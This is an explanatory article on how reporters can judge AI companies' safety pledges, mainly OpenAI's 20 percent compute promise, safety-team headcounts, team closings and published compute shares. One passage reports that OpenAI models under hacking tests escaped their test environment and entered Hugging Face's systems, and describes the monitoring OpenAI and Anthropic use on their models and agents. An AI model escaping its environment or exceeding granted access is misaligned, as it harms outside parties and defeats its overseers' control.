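For two years the public had no figure for how much computing power the team received. In 2026 the technology newsletter Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. According to this summary, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, and on the oldest hardware.

If the figure is taken at face value, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised fifth of compute. If the figure is a share of the number of chips, the team received even less computing power than that, because its chips were old.

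But the figure is a share of an unstated total, which could be the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or the larger amount it had by the time the team closed. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by then, 2 percent of the new total would equal 4 percent of the old one. Tech Brew also doesn't explain where the figure came from. The summary describes memos compiled by Sutskever and notes taken by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI well before the 2023 pledge, so his notes can't be the source.

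The range also matches a figure in Kahn's report. One source there listed the schedules that OpenAI's wording would allow, and in the last of them the team got "1% or 2%" for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The source may have chosen those numbers because the team was getting about that much, or the same person may have later spoken to the New Yorker. In either case, the second report may not be fully independent of the first.

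If the figure is right, whether OpenAI was on track to keep its pledge when it closed the team depends on how the compute was to be spread over the four years. If the team was due a fifth of the 2023 compute every year, it got a small fraction of what it was due. If it was due 5 percent a year, it got less than half. If it was due most of its compute in the fourth year, it was on schedule, so the figure is compatible with the loosest reading of the pledge. But nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI was following such a schedule, and it would be odd to plan a huge final year for a team and then close it in the first year.

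Every public insider account indicates that the Superalignment team did not get a fifth of the compute. OpenAI hasn't really disputed this. Kwon told the senators that the promise was never for one team alone, but he didn't claim that the team had received its share. A reporter can state the finding with some confidence if they make clear that it concerns the team and comes from insiders.

### The Musk trial

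Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Press coverage of the trial doesn't appear to contain any testimony about the 20 percent pledge, even though OpenAI's leaders had to answer questions under oath and the opposing lawyers had good reason to bring up broken promises.

In the case, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's mission as a charity. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty when he testified, citing the testimony of former colleagues and his stakes in companies that do business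 with OpenAI.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, was the witness closest to the subject. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported her testimony that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The exchange was about compute in general, so it doesn't help establish how OpenAI divided its chips.

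According to the same report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team along with AGI Readiness. But reporters covered the Superalignment team's closing as it happened in May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed it then, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. Two years later, either the witness or the reporter may have confused the two closings.

Brockman testified in this trial that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Quartz (2026) compared this with the roughly $30 million that the company spent in 2017. The figure is a company-wide total that doesn't separate out safety work, but it shows that OpenAI's president can state the company's compute spending when a court requires an answer.

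The jury, which had only an advisory role, sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Neither side appears to have put the compute pledge to the jury, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it. The transcripts and exhibits may contain something about the pledge that reporters didn't mention.

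### What OpenAI has spent as a whole

OpenAI could have given one team too little compute and still be on course to keep its pledge, if other teams have used enough compute on the same problem. Checking this would require knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used on work that counts toward the pledge, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

There are a few weak hints about whether OpenAI kept its pledge. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." If nobody at OpenAI did this research, nobody could be using the promised compute for it, but the representative may not have recognised the term. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would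 still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The pledge would be much easier to keep if OpenAI counted "safety-adjacent" work toward it.

OpenAI published one later figure, the 20 percent for its new monitoring, but that is a share of the compute being monitored, not of the compute secured in 2023. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and for every use of its Astra model with tools. It noted that the amount of extra compute needed varies a great deal by type of work.

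The system monitors existing models, so it would be hard to count toward the pledge as worded in 2023, but easy to count under Kwon's wording, which covers safety efforts across the company.

The difference could decide whether OpenAI keeps the promise. Suppose again that a company's compute grows from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, and that on the narrowest reading the pledge requires 20 units in total. If the company monitors a tenth of its compute in the fourth year, and monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by that tenth, the monitoring uses 16 units. The company would have met four fifths of a four-year pledge in one year, with a system it needed anyway to control its own models. OpenAI hasn't said whether it counts monitoring toward the pledge.

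Under the announcement's wording, OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill the pledge, and on some readings it could still deliver all the promised compute in the last months. If it promised a fifth of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, it may have broken the pledge long ago, but only its own records would show that. For now, the evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its pledge, or that it continues to uphold it, as the company states. When the four years are up, OpenAI may well announce that it kept its word. Unless it also publishes the 2023 total and what it counted, outsiders will be no more able to check this than the senators were in 2024.

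## Judging a team's size, its hires and its closing

A safety headcount should be easier to check than a compute pledge. Outsiders can't inspect a company's chips, but they can find many of its employees, who sign research papers, list their jobs online and sometimes talk to reporters. Even so, two careful people counting the same company's safety staff can get totals that differ by a factor of twenty, because they disagree about whom to include.

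### How 20 people become 400

A hypothetical AI company has 2,000 employees, 20 of them on its alignment team. A reporter who counts only that team will write that 20 people work on safety. Another 25 employees study how models work internally or test them for dangerous capabilities. On the product teams, 35 researchers work full-time on getting current models to behave as intended. The safeguards department has 70 people, and about 100 engineers, lawyers and managers spend a fifth of their time on safety. An outside contractor supplies 150 content moderators.

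| Group | People | Running total | Running total as a share of 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment team | 20 | 20 | 1% |
| Interpretability researchers and capability testers | 25 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Researchers aligning current models in product teams | 35 | 80 | 4% |
| Safeguards staff | 70 | 150 | 7.5% |
| Part-time contributors | 100 | 250 | 12.5% |
| Contract moderators | 150 | 400 | Moderators aren't employees |

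All six totals describe the same company on the same day. A critic will probably cite one near the top of the table and the press office one near the bottom, and both would be accurate. Which total is useful depends on what the reader is worried about. Someone interested in research on controlling future systems needs the first three rows. Those rows leave out the safeguards staff and the moderators, who matter to someone worried about abusive images.

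The easiest way to inflate a headcount is to count part-time contributors as full members of the team. In the example, 100 people at a fifth of their time do the work of 20 full-time staff, so the total of 250 is equivalent to 170 full-time jobs. Contractors inflate the team's share of staff when they are counted in the team but not in the company's total. Dividing 400 by 2,000 gives 20 percent, but the 400 includes 150 moderators who aren't among the 2,000. Adding them to the 2,000 brings the share below 19 percent.

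A team's headcount and its share of the staff can also move in opposite directions. If the company doubles to 4,000 employees and the alignment team grows from 20 to 30, the team's share falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Headcount is the better guide to how much research the team can do, since hiring elsewhere in the company doesn't make its researchers less productive. But the share shows more about the company's priorities because it reflects where the company put its new money.

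A wide definition of safety staff can hide resignations. Suppose half the alignment team resigns and the contractor sends 50 more moderators. The narrowest count drops from 20 to 10, but the widest rises from 400 to 440, so the company can truthfully announce that more people work on safety than before.

### Kokotajlo's tally at OpenAI

The best-known estimate of staff losses at OpenAI counted only people working on AGI safety, meaning research on keeping a future AGI system from causing a catastrophe. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nearly half of them had left, leaving about 16 of about 30. The figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

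Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Readers can check the names, which makes the estimate much stronger than an anonymous one. But a drop from 30 to 16 means 14 departures, and Goldman didn't publish a list of the 30 or explain how Kokotajlo chose them. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably learned of the later departures from public posts or from friends still there.

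OpenAI didn't respond at first. A day later Goldman added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI didn't dispute Kokotajlo's numbers in the statement or offer any of its own.

The fraction who left depends heavily on the starting count of 30. Three months earlier, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that "many dozens" of OpenAI employees were still working on AI safety. That article covered all AI safety work, while Kokotajlo counted people working on long-term risks, so the two are consistent. Leike estimated in 2023 that more than a hundred people were involved in aligning OpenAI's current models. With a starting count of 100, fourteen departures would be 14 percent instead of nearly half.

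The narrow definition was soon dropped, much as "to date" had been dropped from the compute pledge. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), published in the same magazine in October, said that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. This turned an estimate about some 30 people into a claim about everyone who worked on safety, including the staff Goldman had mentioned separately.

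Kokotajlo's method also counts only people who leave. If a team of 30 loses 14 people and hires 14 others, nearly half of the original staff have gone but the headcount hasn't changed. The 16 people who remained at OpenAI weren't a team either. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after Superalignment closed, some of them had moved to other groups where they could work on similar projects.

His tally is believable as an informed estimate that a small group of specialists lost a large part of its members within months. People still disagree about how much this matters. Goldman noted that several prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the field's fears were overblown. She also pointed out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways to control existing models, so the departures may have hurt OpenAI's ordinary products too.

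### Counts that companies give themselves

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, which the laboratory published in the same month as Kokotajlo's estimate, reported that its main group working on existential risk had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent by that point in 2024. The group had therefore grown by about 90 percent in under two years.

The post gave no totals. When a reader asked for one, the team member who had calculated the growth rates replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one drew the boundaries, and that the boundary used for the growth rates was "specific but arbitrary". The range excluded people working on the safety of current models. By those growth rates, if the group had 30 members in August 2024, it had about 16 at the start of 2023, and if it had 50, it had about 26. It therefore gained about 14 to 24 people.

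This answer is unusually frank, and most published headcounts need the same warning. The estimates of 30 to 50 people at DeepMind and Kokotajlo's 16 at OpenAI may not be comparable, even though both date from August 2024 and concern long-term risks. DeepMind's group included staff who tested models for dangerous capabilities. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did that work, and it is unclear from Goldman's article whether Kokotajlo counted that team.

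DeepMind's more recent updates don't give the team's size. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that in 2024 their team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, and that this work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". A count of the named team will miss more of this work as it spreads. In a companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised jobs in all the team's research areas, also without giving its size.

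Microsoft has published totals, though for a broader category it calls responsible AI. In May 2023, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* reported that nearly 350 people at the company worked on it, only 129 of them full-time. If the other 220 or so spent a fifth of their time on it, Microsoft had the equivalent of about 173 full-time staff, or half the reported total.

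A year later Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the total had reached 400 and that more than half now worked on responsible AI full-time. The total had risen by a seventh, but the number of full-time staff had risen by more than half, from 129 to over 200, so the headline figure understated the change. However, the added members included existing employees as well as new hires. Existing employees add to the effort if they give up other work to join, but not if their old jobs have only been relabeled, and the total includes both.

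The numbers cited for other companies also measure different things. The two or three people at xAI were a team meant to prevent major harms, the nine at Anthropic were only its societal impacts team, and Meta's 40,000 dates from 2021 and includes contract moderators. Comparing these numbers directly would make Meta's safety staff look more than 4,000 times as large as Anthropic's.

A reporter who needs a current total should send every company the same list of job types and ask for the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each. If a company refuses, the reporter can at least write that it refused, which is more informative than an old number with a vague label.

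### What happened to the teams that closed

OpenAI has closed other teams with safety-related names since it dissolved Superalignment. Reporters usually list them together, though the teams did rather different jobs.

Miles Brundage announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI and that his team, AGI Readiness, was closing. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his job as advising the company's executives and board on how ready they were for AGI. According to Meyer, the team also thought about policies that would help society prepare. It was therefore closer to a policy unit than a laboratory, and its closing didn't stop a programme of experiments, whereas the end of Superalignment may have.

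Meyer's report doesn't give the team's size, but it has some detail about where people went. The economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage wrote that the others were being "distributed among other teams" but didn't specify which. There is decent evidence of a reorganisation for the economists, because they had a named new boss whose job covered the same subject, but only Brundage's assurance for the rest of the team.

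Rosie Campbell was on the team and left OpenAI soon after the closing, telling colleagues that the company no longer seemed to have a place for this kind of policy research. Campbell's testimony at the Musk trial about OpenAI's turn toward products drew on direct experience, but it was one person's view of the company's general direction and doesn't establish why OpenAI closed the team. Campbell's resignation is more useful for judging the closing, because it shows that moving people to other teams didn't guarantee that they could continue their work.

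OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Journalists had trouble working out what the team had done. The first version of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described it as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A later version, which the website Ftrain quotes, described a team meant to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and its employees. The reporter may have confused the team with OpenAI's alignment researchers, who have a similar name but a very different job. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* described the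 team as mainly explaining the mission but also checking that internal operations were consistent with it.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) still called Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor". This is doubtful because Superalignment ran experiments on how to control very capable models, and nothing in Platformer's account suggests that the seven people on Mission Alignment did anything similar. Mission Alignment's closing is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety research. It may be better evidence about how much the company wanted a group whose job was to remind it of its mission.

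Achiam's new title also didn't last. He had left OpenAI by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A reporter who checked in February would have found the team's leader still at OpenAI, but that was no longer true six months later.

Bloomberg Law noted that Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team in 2023, amid wider layoffs, while its total responsible AI staff was growing from 350 to 400. An accurate article could therefore describe the company as either cutting its ethics staff or expanding it. To choose between those descriptions, one would need to know what the team did and whether any of the 400 took over its work.

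### A closing that OpenAI denied

The dispute over the Financial Times report that OpenAI had closed Preparedness in July 2026 shows how little the word "disbanded" may mean. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally reported the closing. Engadget then apologised for inaccurate information and added that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

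The Next Web added a note with OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but left the article itself unchanged. In the note, it admitted that its reporter should have asked OpenAI for comment, but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Meanwhile, the closing had entered the OECD's incident monitor, where an AI-written entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), presents it as fact. Anyone who counts closures from that database will include one that the company denies.

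OpenAI told both outlets that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. No one below Jain is now in charge of catastrophic risks as a whole. That change matters more than whether these people still count as a team, which is largely a question of wording.

The work continued. On August 18 OpenAI wrote that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had slowed the model's development earlier that month but had not disclosed who made that decision. This is the most important missing fact, because without it we can't tell whether anyone in the new structure can stop a model or whether the decision came from the chief executive.

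### Hiring a head of preparedness

OpenAI had put effort into recruiting Scandinaro. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000, and Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). On February 3, 2026, Altman announced that the company had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate". VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Altman also said he would sleep better that night.

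At the time, the hire was reasonable evidence that OpenAI wanted someone in the post and could attract a specialist from a rival known for caution. The salary was weaker evidence because, though large for a person, it was about a thousandth of one percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute that year. Altman said he would work with Scandinaro on changes across the company. The Decoder's report doesn't specify the changes, how many staff or how much compute Scandinaro would have, or whether he could block a launch. Those facts would have revealed more about the job than the salary or the praise.

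The post's history was a reason for caution even in February. Its first holder, Aleksander Mądry, set up the Preparedness team in 2023. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and had stepped down by April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Scandinaro had the title for less than six months, and none of the three seems to have held it for a full year.

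Companies announce hires but often leave reporters to discover departures. Altman publicised Scandinaro's arrival in a post on X. OpenAI made no public announcement when it moved Mądry or when Candela stepped down, and the end of Scandinaro's time as head became public through a disputed newspaper story. Relying on company announcements will therefore overstate arrivals relative to departures, and relying on investigative reporting may introduce the opposite bias.

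Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. The Next Web reported that he now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, which it called a narrower and probably harder assignment.

A hire from a competitor doesn't add anyone to the field. OpenAI hired a safety specialist from Anthropic in February, and Leike and Schulman had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Farquhar and Shah write that many former members of their team at DeepMind now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. A long list of departures is a bad sign about the company they left, but the research may be continuing elsewhere.

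### One safety team or many safety staff

When OpenAI closes or merges a safety team, it usually says that safety staff have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. In a memo quoted by The Next Web, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

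People outside OpenAI have made similar arguments. After the Superalignment resignations, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic. The Next Web argued in August that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while the engineers who know the models best have no part in the assessments.

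DeepMind offers the best evidence for this view. Shah and Farquhar describe installing probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, in Google's products. The change touched many parts of the company's systems, so a research team could hardly have made it alone. But DeepMind spread the work by adding teams while keeping the original one, which still has its own name, leader and research plan. Its experience therefore supports giving more teams a part in safety, but not closing the team that started the work.

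Critics of integration worry about conflicts between safety and the product schedule. The Next Web summarised their argument in July that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. An engineer who raises a concern inside a product team often raises it with the person who sets the launch date and writes the engineer's performance review.

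A separate team also has a visible budget. Outsiders know that OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for compute because the team's members could later describe the requests it had made and the refusals. If the same 25 people had worked in ten different groups, each might have run short of chips without anyone noticing a pattern. Goldman quotes a related warning from Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, that technology companies can weaken those who raise concerns by sowing division among them.

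Spreading a safety team's work across a company can also make objections less likely. A team leader can refuse to sign an assessment or resign in public, as Leike did, and the public will understand roughly what has happened. When several managers share the responsibility, each can reasonably assume that someone else will speak up. The Information raised another doubt about the 2024 changes, which appeared to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board, consisted of Altman and three other board members.

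The critics are right that independence matters, but OpenAI's history shows that making a team separate doesn't guarantee it. Superalignment had a public promise of compute and a co-founder as one of its leaders, yet by all insider accounts it didn't get the compute. The executives who controlled the budget could refuse its requests. A separate team is independent only if it controls its own resources or reports to someone whose success doesn't depend on the next product launch.

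A company could place most of its safety staff in product and research teams, where they would learn about problems early, and still keep a small separate group that reports to the board and can delay a release. If a company says it is closing its separate team to give safety more influence, it should be able to explain why it couldn't do both.

### Telling a reorganisation from a cut

Almost any company that closes a safety team will call it a reorganisation, and sometimes the word is accurate. A reporter can test it with these questions:

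- How many of the team's members are still at the company six months later, and what are they working on? On the day of the announcement everyone may still have a job, as with Mission Alignment, so it is worth asking twice.
- Who now runs each of the team's projects? OpenAI could name a new boss for AGI Readiness's economists. If nobody can name one for a project, the company has probably dropped it.
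- Did the budget move along with the people? Researchers who keep their salaries but lose their compute still appear in a headcount, though they may not be able to run their experiments.
- Who can delay a launch over a safety concern, and to whom does that person report? An example of a delay since the change is worth more than an organisation chart.
- What were the company's safety headcounts before and after the change, using one definition for both? A company that has only moved people around should have no trouble producing two similar numbers.

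## Reading a compute share that a company publishes

A reporter who has a company's safety headcount will want its compute share as well. For a long time companies didn't provide one.

In 2025 CBS News asked all the AI companies in its story *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* how much of their compute they used for safety research, and none gave a number. The article names the heads of Google, xAI and OpenAI but doesn't mention Anthropic, which CBS may not have asked. OpenAI had avoided a similar question in 2024, when it told five senators that it was keeping its pledge but didn't give the share.

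CBS News didn't report whether the companies declined to answer, ignored the question or didn't know. A company that withholds the figure may expect it to look bad. But some companies may never have calculated it, because that requires sorting a great many computing jobs by purpose. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse, since competitors can learn little from a percentage without the total. In the same article, Hinton argued that companies should give "like a third" of their computing power to safety research, far more than they do now. Without the companies' figures, readers couldn't check how far short of a third each company fell.

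### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20. It published the figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

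A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down together, and the company presented the measurements as a way for the public to follow the pace of AI development. This probably explains why the total leaves out the chips that serve customers, since someone who wants to know how fast a company is improving its models needs to see only how it divides its research compute. That total is also reasonable for judging commitment to safety, but so are others.

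The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported Anthropic's caveats within hours, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company called the estimate conservative because it excluded work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safeguard classifiers. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't directly measure how much effort the company puts into safety.

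Both exclusions lower the figure, so "conservative" is a fair word for them. But Anthropic also had to decide what counts as safety research, and some of those decisions could raise the share. For example, a test for dangerous capabilities could count as safety research or as a routine step before a product launch. Monitoring is also hard to classify. IT Home reported that Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or roughly 20,000. It is unclear from that report whether the compute for these checks would count as safety research, as safeguard classifiers or as neither.

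The caveat about how much compute safety research needs is true but hard to use. Ten interpretability researchers might need only a few hundred chips while a training run at the same company occupies tens of thousands, so 1 percent could be plenty. But a company that refused its safety researchers the chips they needed would also have a small share, and could give the same explanation. Since the percentage can't distinguish these cases, a reporter would have to find out whether the researchers had asked for more compute and what answer they got. That was the most useful detail in the reporting on Superalignment.

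### Research that serves two purposes

A lot of research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Anthropic's estimate doesn't count such work as safety research. Dean and Larsen's proposal for public reports on compute doesn't either. They count research as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and they mainly want to prevent companies from making large gains in capabilities under another label.

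A strict rule is sensible because companies have good reasons to describe their research as safety work. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It hopes to have one by March 2028. Anthropic's rule would exclude the compute for building that system from the safety share, because it would also speed up capabilities research.

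However, the strict rule gives a company no credit for safety methods that also improve its products, and those may be the methods it is most likely to use. A company could also still inflate its share by splitting a mixed project in two and labeling one half safety.

### Two accounts of the 12 percent

Anthropic gave another compute figure for the same week, 12 percent, which two news outlets explained differently. EconoTimes reported that about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-driven research and development, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. IT Home reported that safety research used about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research and development.

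If EconoTimes is right, the number is the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work, not a measure of safety research, and the other 88 percent went to work driven by people. If IT Home is right, the number is a safety share, twice the overall one. A reader could then conclude that Anthropic's AI-driven research focuses more on safety than the rest of its research.

The version in IT Home would also mean that AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of the research compute. If it had used 60 of every 100 units, safety would have received 12 percent of those 60, or 7.2 units. But by the overall figure, safety received only about 6 units in total.

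Another of Anthropic's measurements is compatible with both accounts. The company estimated that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That is a share of the work, not of the compute, and one task may use thousands of times as much compute as another.

The IT Home article appeared much sooner and is far more detailed, which counts in its favour. But the EconoTimes version better explains why Anthropic would publish the number. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two ways of using compute to control the pace of AI development: reserving some of it for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. A company considering those options would want to know how much compute safety work and the agents each use. This makes the EconoTimes account somewhat more likely to be right, but the evidence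 is thin, and a reporter should take the definition from Anthropic's own post before using the 12 percent figure.

The EconoTimes headline gives the 6 percent as the share "in July", though the estimate covers about a quarter of the month. The article gives the exact dates but none of Anthropic's caveats, so its readers wouldn't know that the figure leaves out classifiers and mixed research.

### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

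By the autumn of 2026, a reader could find a figure of 6 percent for Anthropic and 20 percent for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is an estimate of the compute used to run one safeguard, as a share of the compute used for only the work that the safeguard covers. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI was more than three times as committed to safety.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. Models that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI wrote in August that before the incident it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers much more and can page staff at any hour. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

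If a company monitors a tenth of its compute, an overhead of 20 percent comes to 2 percent of its total compute. If it monitors three tenths, the overhead rises to 6 percent of the total, but the company can still truthfully report 20 percent. The amount of work monitored, which OpenAI didn't disclose, is therefore better evidence of caution than the 20 percent figure.

The 20 percent also applies only to inference, the running of a model. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, a company uses some compute to run the model through tasks and some to adjust it afterwards. If the running takes 60 percent of a training job's compute, a 20 percent overhead on that part adds 12 percent to the job's total compute. The overhead also varies by type of work, so the 20 percent is some kind of average.

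The 20 percent figure matches the 2023 pledge by coincidence. The pledge was for research on future systems, while the compute used for monitoring depends on how much OpenAI runs its existing models. A lower overhead could even be an improvement, since OpenAI's engineers might learn to monitor equally well with half the compute, which would cut the figure to 10 percent without making anyone less safe. Anthropic would have more to explain if its share of compute for safety research fell by half.

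OpenAI's figure also changed in retelling. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) first gave it correctly, as an overhead relative to the monitored work, but in the next sentence called it "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". A fifth is too high, because even on a cluster that ran only the monitored work and the monitoring, the monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or a sixth.

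The monitoring is still an expense for OpenAI, which won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays are easier to interpret than the percentage because the company had to put off work it wanted to do.

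### How the choice of total changes the share

Dean and Larsen describe an invented company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 21 percent for customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. If all the other research is safety research, the company's press office could calculate a safety share in at least six ways.

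| Counted as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research (4) | All compute in use (93) | 4.3% |
| Safety research (4) | All research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | Research and classifier compute (72) | 11.1% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All research compute (68) | 11.8% |

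The 11.8 percent share is a mistake, because the classifiers are counted as safety but left out of the total. A company makes the same mistake with staff when it counts contract moderators in its safety team but not among its employees. The other five shares are legitimate, and the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute without classifiers, so the comparable figure in this table is 5.9 percent. Multiplying the 6 percent by the fraction of Anthropic's compute that goes to research gives safety research's share of all its compute. That share would be about 4 percent if research got 68 percent of compute, as in the example, and 2.4 percent if research got 40 percent.

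A share can also change while the amount of compute used for safety research stays the same. Suppose the invented company buys 100 more units of compute and uses all of them to serve customers. Safety research falls from 4 percent of all compute to 2 percent, though its researchers have as many chips as before. Its share of research compute stays at 5.9 percent, which is a good reason to prefer research compute as the total when comparing a company with its own past.

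But that total can mislead as well. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow capabilities research, and in their second example it takes only 20 percent of compute. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would rise from about 6 percent to about 17 percent without any extra chips. Such a slowdown might make the world safer, but the higher share wouldn't mean that anyone was doing more safety research. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

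How a company counts mixed research can matter more than any of these choices. Suppose that a quarter of the invented company's capabilities research, 16 units, also makes its models safer. If the company counts none of this work as safety research, safety gets 6 percent of the 68 research units. If it counts half, the share is 18 percent. If it counts all of it, the share is 29 percent, close to the third that Hinton asked for.

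A reporter who receives a percentage should ask for the amounts of safety compute and total compute used to calculate it, and for a list of what each includes. Companies may refuse to give the amounts because these would reveal how much compute they have, but they can still say whether the safety figure includes classifiers and mixed research, and whether the total includes chips that serve customers.

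### What a single week can show

Anthropic's estimate covers one week, and a company's use of research compute can vary a lot over a year. A large training run may occupy many of the chips for months. Safety researchers may need the most compute after the run ends, when they have a new model to study. Suppose safety research gets 6 percent of research compute for 40 weeks of the year and 15 percent for the other 12. If the company uses the same amount of research compute every week, the average for the year is about 8 percent, but a one-week measurement would give either 6 or 15 percent.

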